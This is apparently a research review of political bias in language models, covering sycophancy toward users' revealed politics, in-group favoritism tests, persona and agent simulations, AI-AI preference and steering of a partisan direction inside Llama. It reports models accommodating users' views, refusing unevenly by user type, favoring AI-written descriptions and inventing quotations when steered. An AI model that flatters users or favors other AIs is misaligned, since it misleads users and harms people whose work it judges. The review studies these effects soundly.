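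Role-play is a serious possibility because the introduction is ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" literally describes the asker, but people also use "as a" to assign roles, as in "As a travel agent, plan my trip to Rome." A model that reads the introduction as assigning a role is following an instruction when it answers as a conservative Republican.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is agreeing with its user or playing a role. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) gave six commercial models statements from German voting-advice questionnaires. Some prompts introduced the user as a member of parliament ("I am") and others assigned that role to the model ("You are"), giving the politician's name, party and background. The models' answers moved toward the politician's party by about the same amount either way. These models are now old, but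 the result shows that a model may respond to a description of the user much as it does to an assigned role. The researchers therefore preferred the word "personalization" to "sycophancy", the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users.

In one pair of control conditions in the 2026 experiment, the asker was a researcher studying policy attitudes at either the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the progressive Center for American Progress. The models still moved right for the Heritage researcher, though less than for the conservative Republican. This is the experiment's best evidence of real accommodation, because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation" is hard to read as an instruction to play a conservative.

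Other controls count against the idea that the lean comes mainly from models tailoring their answers to suit an imagined academic. If it did, the lean should shrink considerably when someone else asks. The researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a survey. On the 30 most divisive questions, none of these changed the average distance from Democrats by more than 0.035, while the conservative Republican introduction changed it by 0.47. Presenting the asker as a university researcher also made little difference, but that could be because the models already answer as if a researcher were asking.

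The models also rated the unidentified asker's politics at 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). A moderate would be unlikely to want the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. Perhaps the models expected a researcher to want whatever answer the models themselves rated as correct. Together, the results suggest that models have a default lean and also accommodate users who reveal their politics.

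### Learning a user's politics from conversation

A cleaner test would make the user's politics evident without wording that could assign the model a role. It would include factual questions, to see whether models also abandon well-supported answers. It would count refusals, since a model might answer only some kinds of users.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) avoided the ambiguous "as a" by placing a short biography before each survey question. A typical biography described a liberal Black man in his forties who had finished secondary school, and another version changed only "liberal" to "conservative". On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education made little difference.

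Users can also reveal their side through their choice of words. The researchers asked models whether Britain should give military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after an "unprovoked invasion", or to "the Kiev regime" after a "special military operation". Across many such pairs, the change in wording reversed the side taken 17 percent of the time for models with publicly available parameters and 4 percent of the time for the others. Loaded wording and assumptions moved answers further toward the side liberals usually favor (0.74 points) than toward the other side (0.23). Törnberg and Schimmel found the opposite asymmetry, so models don't seem to shift more easily to the right as a general rule.

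A model may also tailor its answers to a stereotype of the user's group rather than to the user's own views. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on invented news stories. They varied whether the prompt described the user's political type and whether it gave the user's opinion of the story. The description alone moved every model toward the views typical of that type. But the models that responded most to descriptions tended to respond least to opinions (a rank correlation of -0.76).

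When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, the answers from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B shifted sharply to the right. It would be strange to call this flattery, since the answers favored the views of the user's supposed coalition over the position the user argued for. The exact size of these shifts is uncertain because the models that scored the responses agreed less with one another when the prompt contained both the description and the argument.

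Timoneda came closest to running the cleaner test. The scripted users in his 7,500 conversations never named a party or ideology. They made small talk, gave their views on a topic over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted refusals as results and included a nonpolitical question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

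All six systems accommodated users about pizza, by roughly 3 to 9 points on a ten-point scale. On abortion, they differed greatly:

- GPT-5.5 took a position in 93 percent of its answers. On a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), it averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. The average of the two is 6.6, close to the 6.8 it gave users who had revealed nothing. It therefore leaned toward legal abortion and also accommodated, by similar amounts in each direction.
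- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. A study that ignored refusals would miss this.
- Grok 4.3 took a position only 15 percent of the time. When it did, it averaged 4.1 with strongly liberal users and 0.1 with strongly conservative ones. It also argued against strongly liberal users before they had asked its opinion.

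Grok 4.3's resistance to liberals looks somewhat like loyalty, but the earlier Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users. Timoneda can't tell whether Grok's developer intended the change.

The systems that held firm on climate change with skeptical users can't simply have adopted the user's character. Grok, however, fell from 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing to 6.8 with strong skeptics, on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. Gemma, Google's open model, avoided taking a position with skeptics about half the time.

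After discussing abortion, the users asked about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned. All the systems could estimate a user's general ideology, but only Grok's answers on guns changed with the user's views on abortion. Most of the systems did not go from accommodating users on one issue to accommodating the rest of that side's positions.

### What agreement could do to human coalitions

An assistant that agrees with everyone can still affect its users' coalitions, even though it belongs to none. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people and compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with the three months after.

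Political discussion changes with the seasons, so the researchers subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. For example, if liberals' comments moved left by 0.001 in the first winter and 0.004 in the second, the estimated effect of the release is 0.003. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the change would have been the same in both winters without the release. The 2022 midterm elections could have violated that assumption, but the researchers found no similar polarization when they repeated the analysis as if the release had come three weeks earlier.

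Each comment's slant was measured by comparing its vocabulary with speeches in Congress, on a scale from -1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). After the release, comments by liberal-leaning users moved left by about 0.003, and those by conservative-leaning users moved about as far right. This shift was enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. The effect was much larger among people who rarely commented, whose writing also changed the most in ways typical of AI-generated text.

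Meanwhile, comments became slightly less hostile and toxic, which the researchers describe as a fall in affective polarization, or hostility toward political opponents. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, roughly 1 percent of its average, in comments by both liberals and conservatives. Even comments that looked human-written became more civil, and the researchers suggest that people adapted to a politer forum.

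The proposed explanation for the ideological shift is that ChatGPT helps users write replies that agree with the post they are answering. Comments that looked AI-assisted moved from their author's usual slant toward that of the post. This moves a conservative's reply further right when the post is by another conservative, and closer to the center when it is by a liberal.

An assistant that shifts people's replies toward the views in the post they are answering can polarize a forum where people mostly talk to their allies and moderate one where they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conservative posts are at 1, liberal posts are at -1, and conservatives' replies would average 0.4 without help. If the assistant moves each reply a tenth of the way toward the post, replies to conservatives average 0.46 and replies to liberals 0.26. The overall average rises to 0.44 if 90 percent of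 the replies go to fellow conservatives, but falls to 0.36 if only half do.

The evidence for this mechanism is weak. The researchers couldn't observe who used ChatGPT, so they classified the 30 percent of comments that scored as least human as AI-assisted. But nine of the twelve months they studied came before ChatGPT existed, so people must have written many of those comments. The vocabulary measure can also count repetition as agreement. A reply that repeats a post's phrase "illegal immigrants" to criticize it will look more conservative. And accommodation usually means agreeing with the user, who may have asked ChatGPT for help attacking the post.

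Agreement could also strengthen coalitions more directly. In a private chat, the only person to agree with is the user, and nobody from the other side is there to object. Suppose one user suspects that a new policing law reduces crime and another suspects that it doesn't. Each asks an assistant, which agrees with both. If they treat its agreement as evidence, they become more confident in opposite conclusions, although an assistant that agrees with everyone has given them no evidence.

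Each user may also leave with better arguments for their side and repeat them to allies. Wang and colleagues measured what people posted, not what they believed, so their study can't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants that do or don't accommodate their politics, then compare how confident they become in their views and how they feel about the other side.

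## In-group favoritism in model text and agent behavior

An assistant that agrees with whoever is asking has no group of its own to favor, so researchers usually have to supply one when they test a model for in-group favoritism. Some use only the word "we", while others tell the model that it is a conservative, a Hindu or a member of an invented team. In related studies, researchers test whether models favor the work of other AI systems, without telling them who made each piece.

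### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Hu and colleagues tested 77 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They had each model write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", discarded very short and repetitive ones, and kept about 1,000 of each kind. A separate program labeled every sentence positive, neutral or negative. A model showed in-group solidarity if its "We are" sentences were more likely to be positive than its "They are" sentences, and out-group hostility if its "They are" sentences were more likely to be negative.

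The researchers measured both with odds ratios. Suppose 400 of a model's 1,000 "We are" sentences are positive, and 250 of its 1,000 "They are" sentences are. The odds of a positive sentence are 400 to 600, or 0.67, for "We are" and 250 to 750, or 0.33, for "They are". Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2, where 1 would mean no difference. This is larger than the ratio of the counts, since 400 is only 1.6 times 250. They also adjusted the odds ratios for sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

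| Source of the sentences | Solidarity ("We are" more positive) | Hostility ("They are" more negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Models given only the two words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human writing from four training datasets | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| AI replies in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users' messages in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

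Of the 56 models that could continue a bare "We are" or "They are", 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and very slightly more hostility. Most models were about as biased as the web text that such models learn from. On solidarity, 44 were indistinguishable from the human average, and on hostility, 42 were.

When prompted with only "We are", chat assistants tend to ask what the user wants. Hu and colleagues so gave them a random sentence from the web and asked for a new sentence beginning with "We are" or "They are". Most of the resulting odds ratios were below 2, and several models showed no significant in-group solidarity or out-group hostility.

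The longer prompt may explain part of this difference. A few models could respond to both prompts, and the longer one made one of them much less biased and another, Google's text-bison, more biased. In comparisons of open models with their own base versions, instruction training reduced hostility but not solidarity. Preference training seemed to reduce both, but in that comparison the tuned models got the longer prompt.

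Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, repeated the test in Mandarin with five base models and five assistants. All ten showed both solidarity and hostility. The ratios for most of the assistants were around 1.4, while the base models were more hostile to "them" than positive about "us". This agrees with the English results, but most of the assistants came from different model families than the base models, so the two groups differ in more than their post-training.

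Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the bias comes from text. They further trained models from three families on tweets by American Democrats and Republicans, and the odds ratio for hostility rose from 1.83 to 6.50. A small GPT-2 model trained on Republican tweets wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." The version trained on Democratic tweets wrote, "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

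They then repeated the training on filtered tweets. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us" or negative sentences about "them" made little difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the bias more. When they removed all of both kinds, the model was about as biased as before training on any tweets, or less, and its solidarity almost disappeared.

### Whose group is "we"?

These results show that models learn to write more warmly after "we" than after "they". It's less clear that this is in-group favoritism, because "we" doesn't refer to a stable group. A base model continues documents, and "We are" could begin a company's website, a parish newsletter or an apology. One model completed it with "also sorry for all the inconvenience this has caused to you". The "we" in that sentence is an imaginary business, but in the next completion it may be a football team.

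"They" often doesn't refer to a rival group either. In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) looked for the words closest in meaning to "they" in text that five newer models wrote without a political persona. The list included "lovely", "gorgeous", "multicolored" and "shiny", which sound more like descriptions of attractive objects than of a rival group.

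Businesses and clubs use "we" to promote themselves, so sentences beginning with "we" would be more positive than average even without any hostility toward other groups. Negative language can also express sympathy rather than hostility. In Prama and colleagues' analysis, the words that made "They are" sentences more negative included "victim" and "vulnerable". A sympathetic sentence such as "They are victims of a cruel war" would therefore count toward hostility.

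This problem is easier to see in written Chinese, which has separate masculine and feminine words for "they". All five Chinese base models were more negative about an all-female "they" than about the masculine form, with odds ratios between 1.1 and 1.3. But neither word indicates whose side the people are on, and a sentiment score can't show whether the models may have learned prejudice against women or just that texts about groups of women often discuss hardship.

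Among the assistants, only Qwen3-8B was clearly more negative about women, with a ratio of about 1.5. But the researchers' quality filter discarded more than three-quarters of its sentences, compared with less than a third for each of the other assistants.

The results from the filtered tweets also suggest that models learned a way of using pronouns rather than a general contempt for the other party. The filter removed only sentences that contained words like "we" or "they", so a tweet that insulted Trump supporters without those words stayed in. If the model had been learning general contempt, it should still have learned some from the remaining insults. But the researchers measured only sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", so a model that passed their test could still have written hostile sentences about opponents it mentioned by name.

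The evidence from real conversations is inconclusive. Hu and colleagues found that users were more hostile than the AI systems they were talking to. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in Chinese conversations with ChatGPT, where the assistant's ratios were around 2 and users showed no significant solidarity, but their sample had only 493 sentences from users, compared with 3,586 from the assistant. In either dataset, an assistant that wrote "We are proud of our team" may have been drafting a press release for a user.

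### Telling a model who it is

When a model is given a persona, "we" refers to a particular group. Prama and colleagues told models to consider themselves American liberals or conservatives, then had them write the same two kinds of sentence. GPT-4.1 rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for solidarity or hostility, and its ratings differed from people's by an average of 12.6 points.

Personas made a large difference. The sentences GPT-4.1 wrote about "them" averaged 45 for hostility without a persona, 69 with a liberal one and 87 with a conservative one. Conservative personas were more hostile than liberal ones in every model. Liberal personas generally showed at least as much solidarity as conservative ones. Asking specifically for sentences about the opposing party raised hostility by a further 8 or 9 percent on average.

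The difference between the personas shows how models portray liberals and conservatives, but the portrayal could be exaggerated, since the study didn't compare the sentences with what real liberals and conservatives write. GPT-4.1 also judged all the sentences. If it leans left, as audits of OpenAI's models suggest, it may judge criticism of liberals as harsher than criticism of conservatives.

One small open model, OLMoE, scored far lower than the others, at 20 for solidarity and 13 for hostility without a persona. Prama and colleagues attribute the low scores to its training data, which they describe as factual and free of social media. That is possible, but the data included a large collection of web pages. A weaker model may also simply write blander sentences.

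The researchers also tried to train the bias away. They had GPT-4.1 write a moral judgment of each of 3,000 biased sentences, then a more balanced version. They fine-tuned three older models on the balanced judgments and used preference training to make the models more likely to produce those than the originals. Showing the models a few examples in the prompt had reduced the scores by at most 22 percent. The combined training reduced GPT-2's and Gemma-2's solidarity scores by 69 percent each when the models were given no persona.

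The paper's abstract reports that "sentiment divergence" fell by up to 69 percent, but some of the paper's other measures fell further. LLaMA-7b's hostility score fell by 76 percent. The gap in average happiness between words in "We are" and "They are" sentences fell from 0.47 to 0.05 on a nine-point scale, a drop of nearly 90 percent.

These reductions may be weak evidence that favoritism fell. GPT-4.1 wrote the balanced judgments and also scored the results, so the models may have learned GPT-4.1's standard of balance. The models also seem to have switched from political speeches to business announcements, because their "We are" sentences after training used words like "excited", "announce" and "family-owned". A better test would keep the subject the same, for example by asking the trained model to describe an identical misdeed by a member of each party.

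In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave a model an identity, such as "a white person", and a short account of something that had happened to another person, such as being rejected for jobs. The model then estimated how strongly that person felt an emotion, from 0 to 100. The researchers changed both people's race, nationality or religion while keeping the event the same. They used 6,050 real events covering twelve emotions, including sadness, guilt and joy.

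The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair of identities over all the events. The empathy gap is the mean of these pair averages for people from the same group minus the mean for people from different groups, divided by the standard deviation of the pair averages. For race, the gap was 1.73 in Llama 3.1 8B, the most biased of the four models. One standard deviation was about 15 points, so the model rated the same feelings roughly 27 points higher when the two people belonged to the same racial group.

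The gap was smaller in Mistral and Qwen models of similar size. In the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.66 for race, 0.33 for nationality, and slightly reversed for religion. Results from small models may therefore not carry over to larger ones, though one pair of models from the same family isn't enough to show that size reduces the bias.

People also tend to empathize more with members of their own group, so the models reproduce a known human pattern. But a model told that it is a white person may be predicting what a typical white person would say. In Llama 3.1 8B, the empathy gap grew for nearly every type of identity when the prompt gave stronger instructions to stay in character, as we would expect from role-play.

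The model's ratings also seemed to reflect particular conflicts. It gave its lowest ratings for any pair of nationalities when it played a person from Palestine judging the feelings of a person from Israel. The pattern was similar when it played a Ukrainian judging a Russian. These results fit the hypothesis that models imitate group loyalty when given a persona, but they do not show whether a model would favor a group with no history to act out.

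### Agents with arbitrary labels

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, invented two groups with no history, Kappa and Tilon. Like Tajfel's schoolboys, the members of each group had nothing in common except the label. Each simulation had 20 agents, ten per group, all running on the same language model. On each of 500 turns, the simulation picked one agent and a random partner, and the agent chose to compliment its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticize. Lee tested six models under three conditions, running the simulation 20 times for each combination.

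The instructions described "an ongoing social environment" and didn't mention groups, loyalty or competition. Each agent had a personality, such as "diplomatic and fair", and a trust score from 0 to 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5. Fixed rules updated the scores after each action. A compliment, for example, raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral action changed nothing.

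Lee measured each agent's bias as

bias = (average trust in the other members of its own group) - (average trust in members of the other group).

When the model was Falcon and the labels were visible, trust averaged 0.670 within groups and 0.624 between them, a bias of 0.046. The table gives the average bias for every model.

| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation limited |
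|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | -0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | -0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | -0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | -0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | -0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

When group labels were visible, all six models favored their own group. They were friendlier to its members, but none criticized or gossiped more. In one simulation, a Kappa agent running on Qwen3 met a Tilon and then a fellow Kappa, both of whom it trusted equally. It greeted the Tilon neutrally and complimented the Kappa. Anyone who checked only how often agents took each action, and not toward whom, could easily miss the favoritism.

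When labels were hidden, the agents didn't know which group their partners belonged to, so they couldn't favor their own. The absence of bias in that condition confirms that the simulation doesn't produce bias by itself. Lee reads it as a sign that a group has to be salient before it affects behavior, as psychologists have argued about people, but the condition didn't test how noticeable a known label has to be.

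### How small differences grow

The bias in trust depends on the simulation's rules as well as the model. Over 500 turns, each of the 190 pairs of agents meets about 2.6 times. Llama's agents complimented members of their own group about 12 percentage points more often than outsiders. Each compliment adds 0.15 to trust in both directions, so the expected bias is 2.6 × 0.15 × 0.12, or about 0.047. The actual bias was lower, at 0.033, probably in part because trust can't rise above 1.

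The gap was still growing when the simulations ended, and the prompt showed agents their current levels of trust, so early favoritism could influence later choices. In a longer simulation, or one with larger rewards for compliments, the same model would look more biased. Lee also gives the rule of thumb that each percentage point of favoritism adds 0.012 to the final bias, but this would put Llama at about 0.14, which is much too high for these results.

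How often agents favored their own side is therefore a better measure of the model's behavior. This difference is 5 to 16 percentage points in the abstract but 6 to 30 in the body of the paper. The wider range matches the condition with visible labels, in which OLMo cooperated with its own group 6 points more often and Qwen3 was neutral toward outsiders 30 points more often. The narrower range appears to come from the condition with limited cooperation, where it fits every model except OLMo, which showed almost no difference.

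That condition was meant to test realistic conflict theory, which holds that hostility between groups grows when they compete for resources. Each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance on at most two of every ten turns. Average bias instead fell in all six models.

This contradicts the theory's prediction, but the test is weak. Although the agents had less to give, the two groups weren't competing for anything. The limit also kept agents from using some of the actions that raise trust most, which left less room for a gap to develop. A fairer test would offer a prize that only one group could win.

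### Favoritism or a hint in the prompt

Showing the group labels may itself have prompted the agents to act on them. Each prompt listed the groups of the agent, its partner and every other agent, up to 21 labels in all. The description was otherwise sparse, so a model might reasonably treat lines such as "Your group: Kappa" and "Target's group: Tilon" as a cue that the groups should matter. People in psychology experiments also guess what the experimenter wants from such cues.

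Lee tried to rule this out. When the prompt gave only the agent's and its partner's labels, the models kept between 34 and 80 percent of their bias, so repetition made the bias stronger but wasn't necessary for it. This result doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because even two labels can be a hint.

Lee also ran a version that told agents that the groups were competing and that sticking together could help them. Lee reasons that if the models were only following a hint, a stronger one should have produced more bias, but the effect was smaller for four of the six models. However, three of those four responded to the new instructions by giving compliments on 98 or 99 percent of turns, which left almost no room to favor anyone. The fourth, Qwen3, began to direct gossip disproportionately at the other group, which it had almost never done under the original instructions.

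When labels were visible, agents mentioned a group by name in 7 to 31 percent of their explanations. One Qwen3 agent chose to be neutral "since we are from rival groups", although nobody had said that the groups were rivals. The model may have assumed a rivalry because two named groups in a story are often set against each other. If so, it inherited an expectation about groups from human text and acted on it without anyone telling it to be loyal.

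Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the default favoritism that coalitional reasoning predicts. The labels were arbitrary, and the agents weren't instructed to be loyal. But the agents were playing characters with assigned personalities. The models also had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind leading chat assistants, and Lee notes that more intensive post-training might suppress the behavior or change its form.

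### Do models favor other AIs?

If a language model has an in-group, the obvious candidate is AI systems. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer things that other models have described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, then had models write alternatives. In separate prompts, they asked a model to recommend one of two items that differed only in whether a person or an AI had described them, without telling it who wrote which description.

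Models could prefer the AI's version because it was better written. The researchers therefore had 13 research assistants make some of the same choices, also without knowing who wrote each description. They measured bias as how much more often the models chose AI descriptions than the people did.

| Items and author of the AI descriptions | Models choosing the AI version | People choosing the AI version |
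|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The difference is largest for products and nonexistent for films that GPT-3.5 described. Only six people judged each type of item, so the human percentages are rough. The models' percentages may understate their preference because some models tended to pick whichever item came first, as GPT-4 did for 73 percent of the films. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first item would choose the AI version half the time, regardless of the writing.

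The results are good evidence that these models, all from 2024 or earlier, favored AI-written descriptions more than the research assistants did. But the experiment didn't test whether the models recognized the descriptions as AI-written, so it isn't good evidence of group loyalty. A model might prefer the style because it resembles the answers rewarded in post-training, some of which were written by other models. Laurito and colleagues also suggest that some human descriptions may contain signs of the writer's race, class or nationality that trigger more familiar prejudices.

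In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answer critics who questioned whether "identity" was the right way to describe the effect. They accept that the models may be reacting to stylistic regularities, with a halo effect that makes whatever the text describes seem better. They argue that this would still be a mistake, because an advertisement's style is poor evidence about the product, and that it would harm people just as much. A seller who writes her own descriptions loses the sale whether the assistant favors other AIs or only their writing style.

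The distinction matters more for predicting what models will do elsewhere. A model that prefers a certain style will favor anyone who uses it, including a person who has ChatGPT rewrite an advertisement, whereas a model that favors AIs as a group would do so even when they write like people. Researchers could separate the two by randomly labeling the same descriptions as written by a person or an AI. If the AI label made a model more likely to choose a description, regardless of who wrote it, that would be much better evidence of favoritism toward a group.

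## Alliance tracking: what models know about who sides with whom

To favor its own side, a model has to track who is allied with whom, but it can do so without favoring anyone. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a model can identify the sides and whether it acts on that information.

### Finding party inside a model

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for knowledge of who sides with whom in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, using 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023.

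Llama processes text in 32 layers, and at each layer it holds 4,096 numbers for every token. We can think of these numbers as a position in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a set of 4,096 weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how far a text lies along the direction. If there were only two numbers, with weights of 0.8 and -0.6, a tweet at position (3, 1) would score 2.4 - 0.6 = 1.8, and a tweet at (1, 3) would score 0.8 - 1.8 = -1.

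Tam recorded the activity at the last token of each tweet and trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to find the weights that best separated the two parties. At layer 18, the probe had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet had a 94.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC fell only slightly, to 0.935, on tweets left out of the probe's training. Cohen's d, the gap between the parties' average scores divided by the typical spread within a party, was 1.94, which is about as large as the difference in height between men and women.

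Predictions from the first five layers were little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.70, but by layer 14 the AUC had passed 0.92. The party of a tweet's author is therefore much easier to identify after the model has processed the tweet than from its raw words.

When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. This is possible, but the probe had the advantage of training on many thousands of tweets labeled with the author's party. If the model represents only that a tweet is about the border, the probe can still learn from the labels that Republicans tweet about the border more often. The connection between the border and the Republican Party would then be in the probe, not in the model.

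### Party, topic or style

Tam's direction may thus measure party, the topics each party likes to discuss, or how its politicians write. Tam analyzed the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity as a combination of a few recognizable features. Five of the ten features with the most weight had clear political content. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to talk of voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic.

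These features seem to represent topics, at least partly. The feature for attacks on the administration may also depend on who was president, since Democrats also criticized the administration while Donald Trump was in office. Training a probe on tweets from Trump's first term and testing it on tweets from Joe Biden's term would show how much the direction depends on which party holds the presidency.

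Tam reports no control for topic or style. Researchers could compare tweets by Democrats and Republicans about the same bill, matched for tone. They could also test the probe only on politicians whose tweets were not in its training data, so that it couldn't rely on personal habits, such as Senator Rand Paul's "Happy Festivus" tweets every December.

A better control removes the politician's words. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three older open models to write a statement by a named US politician. The 552 prompts differed only in the name. They recorded each model's activity just before it began writing, so there was no topic or style yet to detect.

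They then trained probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of how liberal or conservative a lawmaker is. Political scientists calculate it from records of who voted yes or no on each bill, without using the content of the bills, so it is close to a direct measure of who sides with whom in Congress. The probes accurately predicted the scores of politicians they had not been trained on. They also predicted the political slant of news outlets when the models were about to write as Fox News or NBC.

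A name can reveal a politician's sex or ethnicity, both of which are related to party, but this is unlikely to explain the result for news outlets. The models seem to have learned which side many people and organizations are on. This doesn't settle what Tam's direction measures. Applying it to prompts that contain only names would be a simple way to find out.

### Pushing the model along the direction

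The direction might predict party without affecting what the model writes, so Tam tested it by changing the model's activity during writing. One intervention, called ablation, removes the part of the activity that lies along the direction. In the two-number example, the tweet at (3, 1) has a score of 1.8, so ablation subtracts 1.8 times the weights and leaves it at (1.56, 2.08), where its score is zero. The other intervention pushes the activity toward one party by 15 to 30 percent of its overall size.

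Tam tried both on 150 prompts. When pushed left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive health insurance. When pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman, along with an invented estimate of the tax increase. On the minimum wage, it cited the progressive Economic Policy Institute when pushed left and the libertarian Cato Institute when pushed right.

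Pushing the model left or right even changed its advice on where to live. It recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

The model's choice of sources and cities suggests that the direction is connected to knowledge about alliances, not just to opinions on policy, but the connection is loose. Expanding the Supreme Court has more support among Democrats, yet when pushed to the left, the model invented a quotation in which Barack Obama, a Democrat, called it a "grave threat" to democracy. When pushed to the right, it wrote that a larger court would be constitutional.

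Ablation didn't reliably produce neutral text either. It turned a description of Bernie Sanders into plain biography, but the model still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the model may have a leftward lean stored elsewhere, but that can't explain this right-leaning output. Tam also suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction or reappear in later layers, and either explanation fits the output better. Tam gives examples of steering's effects but doesn't count how often they occur, so we can't tell how typical they are.

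Tam also concludes that models infer their users' party and tailor answers to it, but the experiment didn't vary the user. It shows that a researcher can make the model write like a partisan by changing its internal activity, but not that the model writes that way without intervention, or that a user's politics would activate the same direction.

### From one cue to a whole set of opinions

Someone who knows the alliances can guess a stranger's views on guns from their views on taxes, and might try to guess both from their job. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, tested how much such cues change models' answers. They had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people, described by occupation, interests or background. One was a Sri Lankan athletics coach and another was a French filmmaker interested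 in cultural diplomacy.

Most of the resulting positions were left-wing and socially liberal, but they varied considerably. The researchers measured this variation by how much of the Political Compass each model's characters covered. Coverage was 35 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 49 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. For Qwen2.5, it was 14 percent for the small version and 37 percent for the large one. The researchers also grouped the characters into 15 themes, such as business, sports and the environment, and found that the themes were associated with consistent political shifts.

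Some of these descriptions were already political. One character in the environmental group was an organization fighting water privatization in court. A model that has this character oppose privatization is only repeating what the description says. To show that the model has inferred a whole package of political views, we would need to see the character's views shift on an unrelated issue, such as abortion.

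The researchers also added explicit labels. "Right-authoritarian" moved every model in the intended direction. "Left-libertarian" made all seven more socially liberal. On economics, it moved all three large models left, as intended, but moved three of the four small models right. Those three may have been responding only to the word "libertarian," which in the United States usually refers to someone who favors free markets.

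Bernardelle and colleagues didn't compare the characters with real people, so their results can't show whether models exaggerate. Bang, Kim and Min made that comparison with three American surveys in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). They gave models each respondent's age, sex, race, education, party and ideology, then asked the models to answer as that person. The table shows results for a survey about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 would match the real respondents.

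| Simulated answers relative to real ones | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The simulated partisans are much more orthodox than real ones. A simulated Republican's view on climate policy predicts the same character's view on veterans' care far better than it would for a real Republican. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures may be inflated because it answered all of a character's questions at once and could make the answers agree. The two open models answered each question separately, and their partisans were still too orthodox. Careless answers from real respondents are unlikely to explain the difference, since real people were more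 consistent than simulated ones when they answered the same question twice.

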